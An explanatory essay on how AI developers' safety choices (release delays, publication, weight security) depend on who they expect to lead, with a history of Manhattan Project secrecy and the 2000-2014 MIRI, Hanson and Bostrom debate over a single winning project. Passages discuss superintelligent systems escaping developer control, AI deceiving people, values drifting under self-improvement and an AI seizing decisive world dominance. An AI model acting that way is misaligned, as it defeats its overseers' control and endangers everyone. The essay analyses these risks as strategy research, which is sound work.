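# How AI developers' safety strategies depend on who they expect to lead

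## What a belief about the leader changes in a safety strategy

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. They compete for customers, staff and computing power. As their systems become more capable, there is a greater risk that people will misuse them for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that the systems will act against the intentions of those who run them. A developer's safety strategy is its plan for reducing these risks, including how long to test a model before customers get it, which research to share, and how much to spend on preventing theft. These choices depend partly on the competition. A company that expects to stay well ahead can take longer to release a model, but it may decide against waiting if it expects a reckless rival to overtake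 it.

### Leaders, followers and leads

The frontier is the set of most capable AI systems at a given time, released or not. The developer with the most capable system is the leader, and any developer behind it is a follower. The lead is how far the leader is ahead of a follower, usually measured in months of progress.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows how such a count works. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. For each open-weight model, Raschka took its score on a common index and found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.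 The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap had been only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grew by a day for each day that passed without a better open-weight model.

A lead measured in time is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The follower will need the same amount of time to reach the leader's current position only if it progresses as fast as the leader did.

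### Release, publication and security

A developer's release policy sets who may use a model, when, and with what safeguards. The strictest policy would be to use a model only internally. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported a debate at both companies over whether to do this with future frontier models instead of releasing them to the public.

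Publication policy covers research findings, code and training details. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reports that Anthropic let it share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence behind them, because the details "could accelerate other AI developers".

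Security policy means the measures that protect model weights and research secrets from theft. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to strengthen its security.

Releasing a model lets rivals attempt distillation, which means training another model on its outputs to copy some of its abilities. Releasing the weights makes it pointless to guard them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk in early 2025 that he did not want a very powerful model to reach China by theft or by release, but that neither would concern him if the model were weak.

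### Four beliefs that people run together

Remarks about an AI race tend to mix four beliefs: who is ahead, by how much, whether that developer is careful and well-intentioned, and whether outsiders can see its true position. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent assumes here that China is close enough to overtake the United States during a pause and that it would not pause in return, but he does not say whether anyone could check this.

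A developer can lead the race without deserving trust. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Anthropic is winning but objects to letting its chief executive set the speed for everyone else. Deserving trust requires both good intentions and the ability to build a safe system. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a short reply to people who want well-meaning developers to hurry, argues that good intentions at the leading company do not help, because present techniques do not produce AI systems that do what their operators intend. Anyone who accepts that premise should care much less about which company leads than someone who thinks careful work can succeed.

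The size of a lead depends on how it is measured. Raschka's general index put open-weight models about three months behind in December 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), in its September edition, puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a larger gap in hacking and related skills. These estimates differ partly because they use different dates and compare different models. Even so, a developer that worries mainly about cyberattacks has reason to plan around a different estimate than a developer that worries about sales.

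Public scores do not show who is ahead either. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Mills's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell. Developers have begun to disclose a little more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and where its computing power goes. In reply to a similar disclosure by OpenAI, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share such data. The METR redactions suggest that this is partly because some of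 the evidence that would show outsiders where a developer stands would also help its rivals catch up.

### One decision from four positions

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and believes it is six months ahead of its nearest rival. Its safety team wants three more months of tests and repairs before release, which would take engineers away from the next model. Its researchers have found a training method that produces the same abilities with less computing power, and a rival that read about it would gain two months. Its security staff want to rebuild the systems that store the model's weights, which would set research back a month.

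Doing all of this would use up the six-month lead exactly. If the developer keeps the method to itself, it can run the tests, do the security work and still be two months ahead. There is a strong case for funding the security work, because a thief who copied the weights would wipe out the lead at once, including the months set aside for testing. Sharing a method that made models safer but not stronger would not help rivals catch up. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy to see DeepSeek copy Anthropic's safety techniques.

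If the developer's true lead is three months, the same tests and security work leave it one month behind, and publishing the method would give away two thirds of its lead. The security work takes the same time as before but protects a lead half as long.

Whether the rival is domestic or foreign matters largely because of the law. One statute can bind every developer in the United States, as Amodei pointed out in the same interview, so each can know that the others are running the same tests. If the law imposes the same delay on the follower, the leader keeps its lead. No such law covers both American and Chinese companies. A foreign rival may also have help from an intelligence service, which makes adequate security more expensive, and a published method reaches it as fast as it reaches a domestic rival.

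If the developer trusts the follower to be careful, losing the lead is mostly a commercial loss. It can test for as long as necessary, and whether to publish its method becomes a commercial decision. It still needs security, because the follower is not the only one who would steal its work. If the follower is careless, each month of the lead matters more. The developer then has a stronger reason to stay ahead, and is therefore more tempted to skip the tests that make its lead worth having.

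The six-month estimate may also be wrong because it may rest only on released models. If the rival has a private model four months better than its public one, and the developer has nothing in reserve, the real lead is two months and the tests alone will use it up. The rival is also uncertain about the developer's position, and if it cannot see that the developer has stopped to run tests, it has no reason to stop as well. Tight security and a closed publication policy make this worse because they also hide the developer's precautions. To address this, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's, and verify its safety practices.

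If two developers are tied, neither has a lead it can use for safety work. Three months of tests would put a developer three months behind, and publishing its method would put the rival two months ahead. Amodei described this position to ChinaTalk as a dilemma with "no options", because each side must fear both that the other's system is unsafe and that the other will use it to dominate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same difficulty between companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by carrying on whatever the others do, though all might prefer that everyone slowed down. A law or an enforceable agreement would change which choice is best for each company. Security may seem to be of little use against a rival whose model is just as good, but developers further behind would gain a great deal from stealing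 the model.

A developer that is three months behind a careful rival can do some good by delaying. The leader can spend about three months on safety before losing its place, and if the developer waits three months, the leader has six. The developer loses sales by waiting. It might also offer its training method to the leader privately, though the law makes some kinds of cooperation between competitors difficult. The developer's security matters to the leader too, because anyone who stole the developer's weights would immediately be only three months behind the frontier.

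The release decision is hardest for a developer that trails a careless rival. Waiting leaves the rival's untested model in front for longer, but hurrying adds a second untested model and gives the rival another reason to rush. The case for hurrying therefore also depends on the developer being able to overtake the rival and then make its own system safe. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* denies the second claim. Deciding what to publish is easier. A safety method that needs few enough resources for the rival to adopt may reduce the danger directly, while a method that saves computing power would only extend the rival's lead.

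| The developer's position | Delay the release for tests? | Publish the training method? | Pay for costly security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months ahead | Yes, the lead covers it | No, unless it mainly improves safety | Yes, theft would erase the lead |
| Tied | Only with a law or agreement that binds the rival too | No, it would break the tie in the rival's favour | Yes, mainly against developers further back |
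| Behind a careful rival | Yes, it gives the leader time | Safety methods yes; others privately to the leader, if lawful | Yes, stolen weights would create a new close pursuer |
| Behind a careless rival | Disputed; depends on whether overtaking would make anyone safer | Safety methods only | Yes, the leader could use the method |

Security changes least from row to row, because the thief may not be the rival the developer has in mind. The difference is in how much security the developer has the resources for.

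### The cost of spending a lead

Spending a lead means using the time gained by being ahead for safety work and accepting that rivals will close the gap. Amodei's example to ChinaTalk was spending six months of a two-year lead. Gaining a lead also involves a tradeoff, because a developer that accelerates to get ahead has less time to be careful along the way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that a company in front also speeds up the whole field.

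What a developer loses by delaying depends on what it delays. If it delays a release, it loses customers and revenue, but its researchers can keep improving the model in private, so it may keep its technical lead. If it delays training, it gives up technical progress. Anthropic postponed training in November 2026. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on new capabilities, while keeping its existing products on sale. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) says the delay could grow longer if progress on safety and security disappoints. Delaying only the release sets a developer back less, but it also does less for safety because, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't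 make it safe."

Some writers think that developers and governments overestimate how much safety measures would set them back in the race. The essay *America First* suggests that if American companies slowed down together, open-weight models from other countries would probably slow down too, and the American lead might survive. It calls this speculation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect that race by perhaps 1 or 2%, while America has a tenfold advantage in computing power. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that any safety rule would let China win, but it does not help two companies a few weeks apart, because three months of testing decides which of them leads.

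The value of slowing down also depends on when it happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense while models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, because researchers had nothing relevant to study. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a developer should wait to use its lead until just before models become dangerous, which requires knowing how long the lead will last.

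### Several kinds of unexpected leader

A developer can be wrong about the leader in more than one way, and the remedies differ. For example, it may have prepared for one company to lead when another does. If both companies are subject to the same government, its laws and inspections still apply, but the developer has to assess the new leader's character from scratch.

A leader in another country is a larger surprise, because domestic rules then slow only the followers. *Please don’t win the AI race* describes a scenario in which China's public models are about six months ahead of the American frontier and nobody in the United States can determine China's true lead. An American developer would then not know which row of the table applied to it.

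Sometimes the expected leader does lead, but by less than everyone thought. This error is easy to miss because the developers are still in the expected order, and a developer may discover it only after committing to three months of tests when it had only one month to run them.

A developer that planned to follow may instead find itself in the lead. As a follower, it may have meant to set an example and press the leader to match it. Amodei maintains that this pressure works better when it comes from the leading company, which has more influence over the others. But the others are now trying to match the new leader's speed, and it can no longer blame its pace on a developer ahead of it.

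## 1939 to 1945: Atomic secrecy and the German bomb that was not close

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. This process, called fission, releases energy. If it also releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, it causes a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or a bomb. Physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would build the bomb first. That expectation shaped what American and British scientists published and whom they guarded their work against. Late in the war, Allied investigators could check it against captured German papers.

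### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. By 1935 he was proposing that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien, and some suspected that Szilard wanted money from his patents.

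When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it quiet. Fermi, who thought fission was unlikely to release enough neutrons for a chain reaction, answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

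On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem. He suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing and promised to cable if his colleagues agreed. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about his own fission experiments and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists, who had found the same thing, sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to have the journal hold the papers back.

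Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris on March 31. Authors would still send papers to journals, to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

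Joliot-Curie's group first replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, then said it would publish. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and the group expected copies of any private papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. It doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as it knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French risked losing both the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. A press release had also misled them into thinking that the Washington group had already announced their result. Szilard believed that Columbia could have persuaded the French to join by continuing to withhold its papers, because Columbia would have seen French results while the French could not see Columbia's. His colleagues did not try this, and Columbia released its papers.

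On April 22 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. The publication Szilard had tried to prevent thus helped start the German project. However, a successful ban might not have delayed the project for long. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of learning of fission.

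### Voluntary censorship in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in the United States, which was still neutral, kept publishing. When Szilard asked a government committee to act, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard began with his own paper on reactor design, which he asked the *Physical Review* to hold in February 1940. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it was a suitable moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but agreed when a senior colleague made the same request. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, later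 named plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication.

In June two physicists at Berkeley published an observation of the first step in that process, unaware of its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then used his place on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee would clear harmless papers and circulate sensitive ones to a few researchers, with a promise of later publication and credit. The editors agreed. As German troops were defeating France, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. Within weeks Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no help from the government.

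Weart thinks the carbon figure alone might have changed the course of the war. Later in 1940, German scientists mismeasured carbon's absorption, gave up on carbon, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. If he is right, American secrecy helped keep Germany behind. But Ord notes that Soviet physicists published accurate results on carbon in the *Physical Review* the same year, and that nobody in Germany seems to have noticed. German scientists also worked out the plutonium route on their own in July 1940.

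### What the silence revealed

The missing papers were evidence of secret work. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals and found no articles on nuclear physics. According to Scientific Russia's short biography, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one. The authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed his inference.

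The censorship was public. TIME reported during the war that American scientific bodies had announced it and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk to one issue a month. A year before Flyorov, another Soviet physicist, Maslov (1941), had already argued for military use of atomic energy in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, drawing mostly on papers published abroad. Soviet intelligence had held a summary of the main British report on the bomb since September 1941. Flyorov learned from the silence how seriously the West took the subject, which he could not have learned from the published physics. Ord doubts that the Americans could have avoided revealing this.

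A later deletion revealed more. In August 1945 the US government released an official history of the project, and the first version accidentally included a sentence about reactor poisoning, a problem the government had meant to keep secret. Officials removed the sentence from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and learned from the deletion that the sentence was important.

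### Why Germany seemed to be ahead

German scientists had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist, had stayed in Germany. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead. "We were very much afraid of the Nazis," Weisskopf recalled. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear strategist who later wrote about these scientists, described their reasoning: "There seemed no reason to suppose that Germany could not stay ahead".

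In 1939 it was sensible to guess that Germany was ahead. The German army had a secret fission project by the end of April, while the American effort spent about three years under a poorly run committee with little money. The positions changed in 1942. Hitler decided against a full bomb programme that June, according to *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), an essay that draws lessons for AI from the episode. German officials and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the armaments industry needed the labour and materials. About a hundred scientists took part in the German work, in groups scattered over several cities, according to The New York Review of Books. The American programme, the Manhattan Project, employed about 125,000 people at its peak.

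The Allies kept planning for a German lead because they knew who Germany's physicists were but little about what they were doing. Ord finds it puzzling that countries so afraid of a German bomb did so little spying on the German programme. In an interview with the American Institute of Physics, one physicist recalled checking the lecture lists that a German journal printed each semester. Nearly all the German physicists were teaching at their usual universities, which did not fit an all-out project. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) argues that by the summer of 1942 Britain also knew that Norwegian heavy water was going to only two German addresses, a sign of small experiments, and failed to tell the Americans. Neither clue could rule out a project hidden elsewhere, but both were reasons to investigate sooner.

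### What the Alsos mission found

General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, sent a scientific intelligence unit called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies. It reached Strasbourg in November 1944. The German scientists it captured there would not talk, but according to HistoryNet, Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist in charge, found their papers, including correspondence with Heisenberg, and read them that night. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and "was not likely to have one in a reasonable time", as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

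In the spring of 1945 the mission found Heisenberg's last experimental reactor at Haigerloch, in south-west Germany. The Germans had not tried arranging uranium in a lattice inside the moderator until that February, although Szilard had worked out this layout in July 1939. The reactor had never sustained a chain reaction, which Fermi's reactor in Chicago had done in December 1942. Germany was more than two years behind on this step, though many had thought it was two years ahead.

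The Germans were also wrong about who was ahead. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, quotes secret recordings of captured German physicists hearing the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America" had deceived the authorities. Secrecy had evidently succeeded against Germany, its intended target.

### Why the project went on

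Goudsmit's finding removed the original reason for the project, yet the work continued at the same pace, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. By the end of 1944 the United States had spent well over half the project's money, most of it on building the plants.

According to Ellsberg, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, was the only scientist to resign on learning that there was no German bomb to deter. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he writes that he had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of making the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He also thought the Germans were unlikely to finish first, given how long the work was taking the Americans. He stayed because the Germans might still find a "shortcut", according to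 an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical essay. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The security chief forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so he told them he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Rotblat talked with other scientists about why they stayed, both before he announced his departure and much later. Most often they said they wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He believed most of the scientists had no moral doubts. Politicians had other reasons to continue. According to Szilard, James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, said Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.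 In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had been told the terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them. Byrnes opposed the petition, and it never reached Truman.

Belfield argues that the scientists' mistake brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, because the United States would have struggled to justify the cost in peacetime. This is a guess about what would otherwise have happened, and it is weak evidence of whether the scientists chose badly in 1939. One reader objected that even a small chance of a Nazi monopoly on the bomb justified the effort, and Belfield agreed that the early decisions were defensible. It is harder to defend the lack of any serious review once it was known that Germany was not close to a bomb.

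### The ally that was spying

While the Western Allies overestimated the German bomb programme, the Soviet Union was copying their work. In 1944 the head of the Soviet programme mentioned that one batch of stolen documents ran to about 3,000 pages. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviets were wartime allies, and many of their sources spied out of political sympathy and took no money, so screening people for loyalty to Germany would not have caught them.

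American security officers paid some attention to the Soviets. When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that the central charges were invented. The Soviet spy Fuchs was working in the same laboratory at the time. Houghton records in a dissertation on American nuclear intelligence that the consensus in Washington was still that the Soviets would have no bomb before 1953. They tested one in August 1949. Historians often estimate that spying saved them one or two years.

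A security policy built around the expected leader can therefore succeed against that rival and fail against another. Ord estimates that even an AI developer with security as good as Los Alamos's would lose its key ideas within two months to two years. Rivals would then be so close behind that the developer would have almost no lead to use for safety work, so he concludes that safety research has to proceed alongside work on capabilities. The Soviet case supports only part of this. Even with the bomb's design, the Soviets needed four years, because they also had to find uranium and build huge plants. Someone who steals an AI model's weights, by contrast, has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it.

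### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The comparison is strongest on how people form beliefs about a rival. Belfield advises checking that a race exists before joining it, by watching whether leading researchers stop publishing, where computing power goes and what governments spend. Flyorov used the first sign. Belfield adds a second case, from the late 1950s, when American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, but in 1961 counted only four. Another reader pointed out that all these examples involve overestimating a rival, while the Soviet bomb came sooner than expected. Belfield replied that the examples were meant as a warning and did not establish how common such mistakes are.

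In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the warning to the current belief that China is the chief rival. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and no public sign that China is rushing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The lack of public signs is weak evidence that China is not racing, since a secret project would try to leave none. They also warn that China may start racing if Americans insist that it already is.

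The comparison is weaker when it comes to who could stop the work. The Manhattan Project was a single state programme, and the president could have ended it when Goudsmit reported that Germany was not close to a bomb, but no single AI company can end the competition by leaving it. An AI company also has customers and domestic rivals, so it would still have reasons to hurry if a feared foreign project turned out not to exist.

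Secrecy also works differently for a product, because selling an AI model shows everyone what is possible. Ord counts the bomb's feasibility among the project's most important secrets, and the Soviets expanded their own programme as soon as Hiroshima proved a bomb could work.

The dangers also differ, because a bomb mainly threatens the people its owner targets, whereas Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system could escape its developer's control and endanger every country, including the one that built it. No government gains if a rival loses control of such a system, so even hostile governments have a reason to share safety methods. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

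## 2000 to 2014: The expectation of a single winning project and the first model of an AI race

Between 2000 and 2014, nobody was close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. No project was in the lead, so the few writers who took the subject seriously argued about what would happen once one was. Some expected that the first project to build AGI would win outright, before its rivals could catch up. If they were right, the character of that project would matter more than anything else about the race, and the obvious safety strategy was to have careful people run it.

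### Why one project might win outright

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. The improved machines would find further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence, a process Good called an intelligence explosion.

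An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a complete victory. If two projects are five months apart and an AI system takes four months to go from human ability to far beyond it, the leader finishes before the follower starts. If that takes ten years instead, the follower stays five months behind and can copy, trade with and compete against the leader throughout.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, was the best-known defender of the fast version. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he wrote that an AI able to redesign itself would improve rapidly until it neared the limits of its hardware. He did not insist that this would take only a week, and thought his argument would still hold if it took two years.

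### The plan to get there first

In 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Wei Dai writes in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that Yudkowsky at first wanted AGI as soon as possible because he assumed it would have good values by default. He came to believe the opposite, and the aim became to build "Friendly AI", a system whose values would be good for humanity and stay that way however often it rewrote itself.

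MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) records that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or something equivalent, building this system. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, was less sure MIRI should build it. In early 2013, the two compromised on a mission statement that committed MIRI to ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact.

Yudkowsky thought a small team could win because he believed that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and that architecture depended on a few deep insights. He thought a small group of programmers could supply what a well-designed AI needed at first, and the AI could learn the rest from data. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* described as puzzling his expectation that an organisation of MIRI's size would beat Google or the US Department of Defense. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had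 said that government attempts to develop AI seemed to produce nothing, though he acknowledged that this might change.

He also thought good intentions were not enough to make developers trustworthy. They were common, he wrote, but very few researchers understood that a single misstep could be fatal. He expected that, by default, people with shallow insights would build an AI whose values drifted as it improved itself and then became permanently fixed. The right team, in his view, would have the AI work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, rather than give it the team's own opinions.

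*A conversation about MIRI strategy* (Open Philanthropy, 2013) records a friendly questioning of MIRI's strategy in October 2013. Yudkowsky explains that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". The work did not have to happen at MIRI, but he had little hope of handing safety results to an unrelated project that was nearly finished, because it would have needed to design for safety from the start. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked whether MIRI should be planning its own AI at all, or publishing research that anyone could use.

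Dario Amodei, then a biophysics researcher at Stanford, was also there. He guessed that Google would build a broad artificial vision system within 10 or 20 years, and doubted that an AI with parts like this would necessarily be dangerous. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thought it was fairly easy to rally people behind safety, and found it implausible that an AI built to maximise smiling faces would cover the universe with them (MIRI, 2014).

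### Whether the winning team should work in secret

What MIRI should publish depended on the answer to Karnofsky's question. If MIRI was going to build the AI itself, it could keep its discoveries secret to avoid helping careless projects, but a secret theory of safety would be worthless if someone else built it. A commenter on *What I Think, If Not Why* compared such a theory to the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which does no good if nobody knows about it.

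Other commenters debated whether a team could hide an intelligence explosion that took two years. One pointed out that the world might notice after the first year and spend the second destroying the AI. Another asked what the team would do if an insider threatened to go public unless it changed the design. Optimists replied that Apple and hedge funds keep secrets reasonably well.

Dai, who says he had argued against the plan since 2004, objects that a small team "aiming for speed and secrecy" could not check its own work well enough to justify switching the AI on. He compares this with cryptography, in which researchers have published proofs that a system was secure and, after years of public attack, still found that an assumption was wrong. Most people would also have refused to trust MIRI with that much power if they had known what it planned.

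Dai adds that the plan encouraged others to join the race, including the AI company DeepMind and later OpenAI. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, first heard about AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky introduced the company to an early investor. One person replied to Dai that these were effects of Yudkowsky's talks and contacts rather than of the plan. DeepMind took a very different technical approach and probably never regarded MIRI as a competitor. The objection seems right about DeepMind's motives, but talking publicly about how powerful the first AGI would be also gives ambitious people a reason to build it.

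### Hanson's case for many contributors

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued with Yudkowsky on a shared blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that improves its own tools in private, uses the improved tools to make still better ones, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what could convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

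The nearest real example Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, usually from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's results did too little to improve his team's own abilities, whereas an AI could redesign its own mind.

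Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. Either probability would justify some research on the danger, but only one closer to Yudkowsky's would justify building a safety strategy around one team's victory.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in New York in 2011 about whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) reduces their disagreement to how many powerful insights into the architecture of thinking remain undiscovered. Yudkowsky thought there were many, because people reason badly in known ways yet have completely dominated chimpanzees. Hanson answered that humans owed their success to culture, which let them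 accumulate and share discoveries. He expected AI to improve mainly through more knowledge and computing power, which are available to every team.

Developers have since stayed closer together than Yudkowsky's picture suggested. By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was about three months behind in December 2026. That supports Hanson so far, but he and Yudkowsky were arguing about what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI, when three months might be a long time. Hanson's argument from the structure of the brain looks weaker now. Open Philanthropy (2016) reports that he thought an explosion very unlikely because the brain seems to consist of many different modules. Today a single model, trained in largely the same way for everything, writes software, proves theorems and translates.

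Hanson drew nearly the opposite lesson about secrecy. He argued that someone who fears that one competitor will dominate should want information to leak, because rivals then copy the best design and the winner's margin shrinks. He thought shared technical standards would help by making leaked information easier to use, and that competitors who own parts of one another would care less about who wins. He also warned that most people who thought Yudkowsky could build a world-dominating AI would see the plan as an act of war, however kind the AI's intended values. Yudkowsky agreed that competitors who share values are more likely to share information, but did not expect AI projects with different values to do so.

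### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the single-winner argument its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its owner dominate the world completely. He argued that whether a frontrunner would gain one depended on how far ahead it was and how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Two projects would be unlikely to make this transition at the same time if it took hours or days, but several probably would if it took decades. If it took months or years, he thought either outcome was possible.

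Bostrom acknowledged that a leader might not use its advantage. The United States, for example, was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to rule the world. He doubted that a superintelligent AI would show the same restraint, because much of what holds human governments back, such as aversion to risk and the difficulty of coordinating many people, might not apply to it.

A leader can widen its lead by reading everything its followers publish while keeping its own results secret. Bostrom thought an AI might be better at keeping secrets than any human organisation, since a system made of loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe and no equivalent of the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs. If Bostrom was right, the leaks Hanson described would stop just when they were most needed to hold the leader back.

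### A race in one move

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offered a simple mathematical answer to how careful a leader can be without being overtaken, which none of these arguments shows. The journal *AI and Society* published a version in 2016.

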